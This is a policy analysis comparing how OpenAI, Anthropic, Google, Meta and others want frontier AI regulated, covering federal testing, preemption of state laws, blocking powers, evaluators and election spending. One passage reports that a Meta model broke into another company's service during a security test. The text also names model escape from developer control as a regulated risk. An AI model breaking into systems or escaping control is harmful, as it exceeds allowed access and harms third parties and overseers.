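Khan's main worry is that California would lose the power to enforce SB 53 years before a federal system is working. Congress can override a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would need years to develop the tests and standards that are supposed to replace it. A similar delay followed a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

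OpenAI's phrase "in place" could mean working rather than merely enacted, which would allow a better sequence. Congress could make that meaning explicit by delaying preemption until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations. It would also have to specify which state laws address "the same" risks. Khan expects years of lawsuits over that phrase if a statute uses it unchanged.

### A mandatory test without a veto

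OpenAI's most ambitious proposal would make federal testing compulsory. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. OpenAI does not specify who would decide when CAISI was ready.

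The center would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes. OpenAI says the center's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. The law would also define how much a later version could change before it needed a new evaluation.

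CAISI would have to finish its evaluation by a statutory deadline. If it ran late because of staffing, hardware or other constraints, the developer could release the model "without penalty". Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes all 30, and CAISI can run two at once. If four companies each submit a model on the same day, two of the models could be released after 30 days without a federal evaluation.

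As Khan puts it, the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. With the center's $10 million budget, it would not bind developers very much. The deadline does protect developers, because an underfunded agency could otherwise delay a product indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. But OpenAI's proposal makes no exception for delays that a developer causes, for example by giving testers access late. Congress could set a deadline and still treat those delays differently from the agency's own.

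Federal testing could change what companies do even if the government had no power to block a release. Few companies would want to publish a federal finding that their new model helps people make nerve agents. If a company released the model anyway and someone used it to make one, the finding would be damaging evidence in court. The extent of the damage would depend on the liability rules, which OpenAI covers in a single sentence.

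OpenAI wants a separate system for risks that arise between releases. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds, looking at security, progress toward recursive self-improvement and the most capable models in use inside the company. Khan questions whether this needs a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

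### Anthropic's framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that regulators should test frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. He wrote that the release of models that don't meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed."

Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. Amodei says rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have targeted the wrong things. He says Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy showed that a rigid list can lead a company to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A statute is also harder to revise than a company's own policy. He thinks the hacking ability of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, ended the case for waiting. He also says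 models may soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, in which case he would want stricter rules than these.

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close a gap in the state laws, under which a start-up with no revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget would not face the heaviest duties.

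These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety policy, a report on each significantly more capable or less protected model, and an overall risk report every six months. They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days. As in OpenAI's plan, the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if it injured no one.

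Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start using an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's best models, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign them at random.

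Anthropic is less definite about enforcement. It wants penalties that grow with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations, but it names no rate. On blocking models, it sets out options and lets lawmakers combine them. In the fullest version, an agency could act on any of four findings:

- the developer did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
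- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic also suggests treating models with equal abilities equally and providing fast judicial review.

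Two days after Anthropic published this framework, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's position was consistent, since the framework calls for equal treatment and Commerce had restricted only one developer's models.

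Anthropic also wanted tighter limits on federal preemption of state law than OpenAI did. It wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law at least matches the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the functions it takes over, and courts should resolve doubts in favor of the states. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that followed the federal rules would not be immune from state lawsuits.

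| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | CAISI tests the most capable models before public release, once it has the capacity and within a deadline | The developer tests its own models, and an independent evaluator regularly publishes a review |
| Power to block | None; CAISI recommends changes | Yes, on specified findings and possibly only through a court |
| Audits | Yearly outside audit of compliance, plus periodic technical assessments | The developer certifies its own compliance each year; the outside evaluator reviews its risk reports |
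| Liability | Accountability for severe harms and no "blanket" safe harbors | Compliance gives no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability |
| Preemption | State laws on the same risks, with the federal framework in place | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for the functions it covers |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Periodic outside assessments of highly capable models in internal use | Six-monthly risk reports include internal models that are substantially riskier than released ones |

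Neither plan clearly requires an outside test before a company starts using a new model internally.

### The draft bill of October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but that claim is only partly true.

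Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

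Going to court was one of the June options. The draft's requirement of an "imminent" risk for any block was a bigger change. In June, Anthropic had described an agency that could act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, or simply because the developer had skipped its evaluation. It had required an imminent risk only for emergency measures taken before a court had ruled.

The draft's rules for evaluators were also looser than Anthropic's proposal, which included published standards and suggested licensing. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

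The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

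Hashim's second point is right about speed. In June, Commerce restricted two models with one letter on a Friday afternoon, which the draft would have forbidden. But that letter rested on doubtful legal authority, and a court might have struck it down. A narrower power could be more useful if it survived a legal challenge. The draft's weakness was that it offered little for serious risks before they became imminent, when stopping a release would do the most good.

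Anthropic conceded part of the criticism. It told lawmakers that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc's report mentions no similar promise about the test for blocking a model.

### Slowing the frontier

Anthropic also wants to limit how fast AI improves, which OpenAI's blueprint does not propose. Anthropic's request has become more specific over time. On June 4, it argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. At that point, it mainly offered to study how companies could verify such a pause. Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by any one lab or company.

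In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace" of improvement because safety work could not keep up. Major developers backed the call, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that it might prevent a coordinated pause. A statute requiring a slower pace would avoid most of that problem, because companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

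On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

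A speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum it wants Congress to impose. The company could fairly reply that if it waited longer while others didn't, competitors would pull ahead, whereas a law would slow everyone in the United States equally. It did voluntarily accept some of that disadvantage by delaying the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Still, the gap between the two waits gives some idea of how much caution a company thinks it can exercise without a law.

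### Ten days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 20. On March 10, an evaluator finds that the model can guide a person with little training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, and that a patient user can get around the safeguards. The developer has no fix.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would report the problem and recommend a remedy, such as delaying the launch or removing the relevant knowledge from the model. The company could still release the model on March 20, but it would have to publish the finding, its response, and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk was under control. If those reasons were poor, it might later face a penalty for breaching its duty to apply appropriate safeguards.

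If CAISI found the flaw but did not complete its evaluation by the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants to ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. Agencies could not use this model until it had completed such an evaluation, but they could then use it even if it had done badly, because OpenAI's proposal does not require a good result.

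Under the fullest version of Anthropic's framework, the same finding would be grounds for government action. The agency could seek an order against the release, and if the danger were imminent, Congress could let it act first, with court review afterward. But Anthropic's text refers to the risk of models "as deployed", so lawmakers would need to make clear that the agency could act before March 20. Amodei's essay suggests that he intends the agency to have this power.

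An outside evaluator also might not have seen the model by March 10 under Anthropic's framework, which calls for regular reviews but sets no deadline before each release. Congress could combine OpenAI's plan, which is better at ensuring that an outsider finds the problem in time, with Anthropic's, which is better at ensuring that someone can act on it.

Under the October draft, an evaluator who judged the risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The government would then have about a week to persuade a federal judge. Judges can issue emergency orders that quickly, but government lawyers would have to show that mass casualties were foreseeable and imminent from a model nobody outside the company had used. If the evaluator thought an attacker would need a year to make the virus, the risk might not count as imminent, and the launch could go ahead.

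### What the companies did about state bills

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for changes and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without quite endorsing it. He now says he has mixed feelings about the bill.

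The companies' positions on the three laws that passed grew closer over time. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a federal testing agreement or the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next month, shortly before the legislature passed it.

Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic was late to support RAISE. In June 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark complained that an earlier version was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act when Governor Hochul signed it. By June 2026, OpenAI was calling all three state measures the foundation for a federal law, although SB 315 had not yet been signed into law.

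WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, if the developers had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is hard to reconcile with what it wrote two months later about preserving accountability for severe harms. The bill's protection was conditional, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a "blanket" safe harbor, but the conditions were easy to meet. A company that published its reports and was merely careless would have been protected, and most lawsuits over accidents are about carelessness. OpenAI either changed its mind or meant something weaker by accountability than most readers would assume. Anthropic's record on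 liability is more consistent, since it opposed the bill's liability shield in April and ruled out immunity for compliant developers in June.

OpenAI's record on preemption looks more consistent than Anthropic's. OpenAI has preferred federal rules to state ones since at least 2024 and says so openly in its blueprint. Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. It then circulated a draft that would have overridden the central parts of state laws it had helped to pass, in exchange for a federal power that would rarely apply.

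CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Supporting those laws therefore placed relatively little burden on OpenAI and Anthropic. Their positions on liability and on blocking releases, where a law could burden them heavily, are better evidence of their intentions.

### Whether the proposals favor large developers

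Critics have long suspected that large AI companies ask for regulation because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

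Khan argues against OpenAI's version, saying that audits and federal evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up just as it tried to join the leaders. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 20 percent of the revenue of one earning $100 million.

OpenAI replies that its rules would cover only the most capable systems and should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". It gives no threshold, so nobody can check whether the rules would do that. Anthropic does give numerical thresholds, which resolve much of the criticism. A challenger with $100 million in AI revenue and a $400 million research budget would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, however powerful its model. That protects competition but sacrifices some safety, because a small company's model can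 be as dangerous as a large one's.

Speed limits are harder to defend on this ground. A rule that slows every leading developer equally also helps whoever is ahead stay ahead, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that good practices spread when a leading company adopts them first. The six-week training delay is some evidence of such sacrifices, but it cannot settle Anthropic's motive because the delay was a small sacrifice and the company would also gain from the law.

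Hashim, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's business interests made the October draft too weak, and that passing it could prevent a stronger law. Large developers can gain from weak rules as well as strict ones, particularly if those rules override state laws and let the developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

Outsiders cannot be sure why a company supports a given rule, but Congress can assess the rule without knowing. It can look at who pays the evaluator, who can stop a release, and what happens to state law in the meantime. Anthropic's June framework would restrain the company more on the first two points than the bill it later took to Congress.

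## What do other developers, trade groups and investors want?

Google wants developers to fund their own regulator under government supervision. Meta wants officials to see new models early but not to delay their release. In 2023, Microsoft proposed requiring licenses for highly capable models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for today. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and the investors behind the largest AI campaign fund care most about preemption, which would replace state AI laws with one national rulebook, preferably a light one.

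### Google's industry-funded regulator

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It would be modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee FARO.

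A company would join once it had developed a frontier model. FARO would at first use the states' threshold of 10^26 training operations. Either FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would then replace that figure with a test of what a model can do. Each member would:

- publish a safety policy and follow it;
- have an outside auditor check once a year whether it had done so;
- attest to FARO, before releasing a materially new model, that it had followed its policy and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.

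Once FARO adopted technical standards, auditors could check the models against them. Google would also keep the early government access in the June order.

Google writes that FARO would "verify" developers' safety practices before a launch, but it doesn't explain what would happen if FARO found them inadequate. Google also leaves unclear how much of the plan would be binding at first. It describes bodies like FINRA as enforcing binding rules on their members, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the audits "voluntary" when he announced the plan (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). The paper says only that developers "could" hire auditors in the near term and "could be required" to submit models to fuller audits later.

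The audits would also be more private than those in Illinois, where companies must publish a redacted report. Under Google's proposal, auditors would receive a predefined set of documents, companies could fix problems before the report became final, and the report would go to FARO in confidence. Google wants to keep security findings from people who might misuse them, but redaction can do that too. If Congress adopted Google's version and preempted the Illinois law, the public would learn less than it will under current law.

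In July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI lab, DeepMind, went further by calling for an industry-funded body that would review frontier models before deployment and coordinate action across the industry if serious risks emerged, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Unlike an attestation, which depends on the developer's own work, a review by outside experts could catch a danger that the developer had missed.

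On preemption, Google says it has supported state laws that require safety policies, transparency and incident reporting, but that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found no explicit position on preemption in Google's.

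Google's support for state laws may not extend to much stricter ones. A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as Google's annual audits. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with the other two companies over the proposal. Anthropic presumably supports it, since its own framework calls for regular outside evaluations.

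Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by seeking a special regulator for frontier models and mostly existing law for everything else. Among frontier risks, Google's proposed capability test would cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention a model that evades its developer's control, which all three state laws cover.

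The Trump administration has considered something similar. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September the administration was weighing a body like FINRA against a voluntary rating scheme like the film industry's. A film studio can release a movie without a rating, so a developer could presumably release a model without one. A FINRA-style body could be much stronger, but only if Congress made membership compulsory, as federal law does for most stockbrokers. Otherwise a developer could leave whenever it disliked a rule.

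### Meta's case against a fixed review

In August, Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the greatest danger is that one company, government or AI system will gain too much power, and that the best protection is to give everyone access to very capable AI. He argues that one person with sole access to a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, defenders would use it to repair their systems.

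He therefore opposes a review that holds every model back for a set time. He proposes that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help find and patch weaknesses. Suppose a model finishes training on September 1 and the developer plans to release it on September 15. Under the reported federal framework, officials would prefer to see it near the end of those two weeks. Under Zuckerberg's plan, they might get a version in July and have two months to protect power companies and banks. But a July checkpoint might lack an ability that the finished model has, so early access works better for preparing defenses than for judging whether the release is safe.

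Zuckerberg describes this arrangement as a "close proactive collaboration" and doesn't propose a penalty for companies that refuse. He supports keeping export controls on chips and limiting the production and distribution of materials that could be used in biological or chemical weapons, but these binding rules mostly apply to people other than AI developers. He would adjust the approach to AI's biological risks "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is reasonable for frequent, small harms, but much riskier for a pandemic, where the first example could kill a great many people.

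Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could restrain the company more than a promise by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg alone, but no law would back the board's decisions. He may mean Meta's board of directors, and he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect it.

The week before the essay came out, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's service during a security test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that an outside testing firm had accidentally given the model internet access. Because the accident happened during testing, rules on how developers and their contractors run tests might prevent similar ones, but checkpoints shared with the government would not obviously do so.

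Zuckerberg also discussed the proposed national regulator with Trump by phone in the week of August 17. According to a senior White House official cited in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg raised objections but did not ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the regulator should share Trump's light-touch approach. Appointments could matter as much as the text of a law, because a regulator with broad powers can choose to use few of them.

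### Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and Amazon

Microsoft's main policy statement, a 2023 blueprint, is the most demanding of the five that Pielemeier and colleagues compared. The company proposed a new agency that would license highly capable models before deployment, as well as the data centers that train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs and publish annual transparency reports. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved.

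Microsoft wrote this before Mythos, the state safety laws and Trump's return to office, so it may not want all of it now. Its president, Brad Smith, has more recently criticized the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". This complaint about how the rules work doesn't show whether Microsoft wants Congress to override the states.

| | What it would accept as binding | What it would leave voluntary or to companies | Preemption |
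|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Rules written by an industry-funded body under federal supervision | Outside audits, at least at first | Federal lead on national security; no explicit position on overriding state laws |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licenses for highly capable models and the data centers that train them | Outside testing would be part of licensing, with no separate audit system | Smith criticizes the patchwork; no clear position on overriding state laws |
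| Meta | Chip export controls and limits on dangerous physical materials | Sharing unfinished models with the government, and decisions about release | Pielemeier and colleagues attribute no position to Zuckerberg's essay |

The actions of xAI, Nvidia and Amazon are weaker evidence of which legal requirements they would accept. xAI has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, and its parent company, SpaceX, signed the Accord. Nvidia also signed the Accord and attended the August briefing on federal testing. Amazon joined the 2023 White House commitments, reported the bypass that led to the restrictions on Anthropic, and is helping Anthropic draft a severity scale for such findings. A company could do these things because it wants binding rules, or because it hopes cooperation will make them unnecessary.

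Elon Musk reportedly lobbied against Trump's voluntary testing order in May. But in September, he joined Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in calling for developers to pace AI development, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). Musk was speaking personally, and his call does not establish which laws xAI would support.

### The arguments for lighter rules

Google argues that frontier AI is "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy". The state laws, for example, set a training threshold of 10^26 operations. If a new method let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the model could fall below that threshold, and a legislature would have to act to cover it. Google expects an industry body to revise its standards faster.

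The rapid pace of AI development justifies keeping technical details out of a statute, but it is a weak reason to avoid binding duties. Congress could require developers to test for severe risks and let an agency update the tests. OpenAI's plan for mandatory federal testing would work roughly this way. The pace also makes it risky to wait for voluntary norms to settle, as Amodei concluded after seeing how well Mythos could hack.

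Google also says FARO could address the government's shortage of experts by paying market salaries and hiring people with security clearances. The federal testing center's $10 million budget strengthens this argument, since a regulator that can't evaluate a model may approve a dangerous one or delay a safe one.

Congress could give the center more money and exempt it from ordinary pay limits. Experts at an industry-funded body, however, would depend on the companies they judge. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI labs must make decisions in the public interest.

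The comparison with FINRA is weak on this point. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can discipline one without much financial risk. If five frontier developers funded FARO equally, each would supply 20 percent of its budget. Compulsory fees set by the supervising agency would reduce the influence this gives them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that such design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works.

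**Competition with China.** Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable" and that a policy delaying American releases by a month could put it at risk. A 30-day review that delayed a release by its full length would use up half of that lead. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly harm national security more than any single problem with the technology.

But most of the proposed safety rules would not delay a release. A company can publish a safety policy, report incidents, protect its model weights and hire an auditor while it keeps selling its models. Protecting the weights better should also help preserve the American lead, since a foreign government that stole them would catch up at once. Competition with China is a more serious objection to a long review before release. But Zuckerberg accepts that taking more time might be safer when American labs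 are further ahead, so his disagreement with supporters of review is partly about who should decide when to wait.

His support for open models also makes the argument harder to apply. Anyone, including a Chinese competitor, can download an open-weight model. Zuckerberg answers that rivals copy innovations within months anyway and that America gains if the world builds on its models. But if rivals copy that quickly, a one-month delay sacrifices less lasting advantage than he suggests.

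In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects because businesses would adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

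Even if those assumptions are right, the figure is of little use for judging frontier safety laws, because it covers state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025 alone. A hospital might put off buying diagnostic software because of a state law on medical AI, and the delay could reduce growth and tax revenue. SB 53 would not affect that hospital's obligations, since it applies only to the few companies that train frontier models. Congress could preempt the rules that slow adoption and keep the frontier laws, or do the reverse.

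**Conflicting state laws.** CCIA also worries about having to follow different rules in different states. It asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it in 2026. Smaller companies have more reason to worry about fragmentation because they have fewer lawyers to track dozens of bills.

The three frontier safety laws conflict very little so far. A developer that reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in each. Complying with all three laws mostly adds duplicate paperwork. State laws could diverge more in the future. The Massachusetts proposal, for example, would require evaluations every four months, which no other state does.

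A federal law that set only a minimum would not settle this, because states could still go further. The sponsor of a House bill proposed such a law in November, so CCIA has to decide whether it would support one. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has also warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenges. The Software & Information Industry Association, by contrast, has mainly asked for a formal federal process to replace one-off decisions, which a company could want whether the rules were strict or light.

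### Smaller and open-weight developers

Smaller developers fear that if the government leaves them out of federal testing, customers may prefer closed models that appear to have its approval. They also fear that being included may subject them to requirements designed for much richer companies.

Smaller and open-source companies had little chance to raise their concerns before officials finished the testing framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that the White House generally left them out of its discussions of the framework. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what a submission would mean.

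Suppose a bank is choosing between a closed model that federal officials examined for 30 days and an open-weight model that performs equally well but that its developer could not submit for review. No rule stops the bank from choosing the open model, but if something goes wrong, the manager who chose it will have to explain why the bank used an unreviewed model. The bank could choose the closed model for that reason alone, even though the government has announced no passing standard and the review may have found serious problems.

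The framework's reported security requirements could make inclusion expensive. During a 30-day review, a large company can keep selling its existing models, but a start-up with one model might have nothing else to sell. Early access for trusted partners would also be awkward for an open release, because the developer can't control who has the weights once it publishes them. Officials would have to finish any staged access before then.

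The government could reduce both problems without requiring every small company to take part. It could publish clear terms for submission and let developers of open models volunteer. The Commerce Department's testing center already evaluates Chinese open-weight models after their release and could do the same for American ones. Customers could then compare test results, which are more useful than knowing that a closed model went through a secret process.

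Meta has something in common with both groups. It attended the White House briefing in August, and days later it said it would resume releasing open-weight models. It released Muse Glimmer first and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios reported. Zuckerberg wants the government to loosen training-data restrictions that he says put American open models at a disadvantage, and to protect developers' freedom to train on other models' outputs. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models. Google also joined a statement supporting open-weight models in July, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

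Smaller companies may welcome that support, but Meta and Google don't share all of their interests. Both could afford a federal review and already have officials' attention. A small developer that fully agreed with Zuckerberg's essay could still lose customers to Meta if Meta's closed models had been tested and the small developer's models had not.

### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, have fought over AI rules. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

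Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The couple's gifts do not make the network's goals OpenAI's policy. The company's own plan includes mandatory federal testing, which is hard to describe as light regulation.

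Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Because these gifts came from the company, they are better evidence of its policy than Brockman's are of OpenAI's, but they don't count as campaign spending.

Sledge found from federal election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. About 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, went to one Democratic primary in New York City. The spending centered on Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Stan gives a somewhat higher total for the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

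Bores lost even though the side backing him, which wanted stronger AI rules, spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The result was not a clear defeat for AI safety rules, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Opponents of stronger rules therefore helped to elect someone who may well support them. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

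After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Just before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Such spending does little to change who wins, though it may earn a network some goodwill in Congress.

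The largest amount spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two committees linked to Leading the Future used to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The nickname and the ballot results suggest that AI hurt Graham mainly because voters opposed data centers, so her defeat is weak evidence of what voters think about audits or incident reports.

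AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. That count leaves out state races, where Meta has its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project. State legislators wrote every existing frontier safety law, so a dollar spent on state races could matter more than a dollar spent on congressional ones.

Some of the federal spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

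In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

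## Why has Congress not settled the question?

The White House and much of the AI industry want one national set of AI rules in place of state ones. Many legislators in both parties won't give up the state laws unless Congress enacts strong federal requirements, and nobody has found terms that enough of them will accept. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to bar state AI laws without adding such requirements. In 2026, several members wrote bills that would replace state laws with federal requirements, but none had become law by early December.

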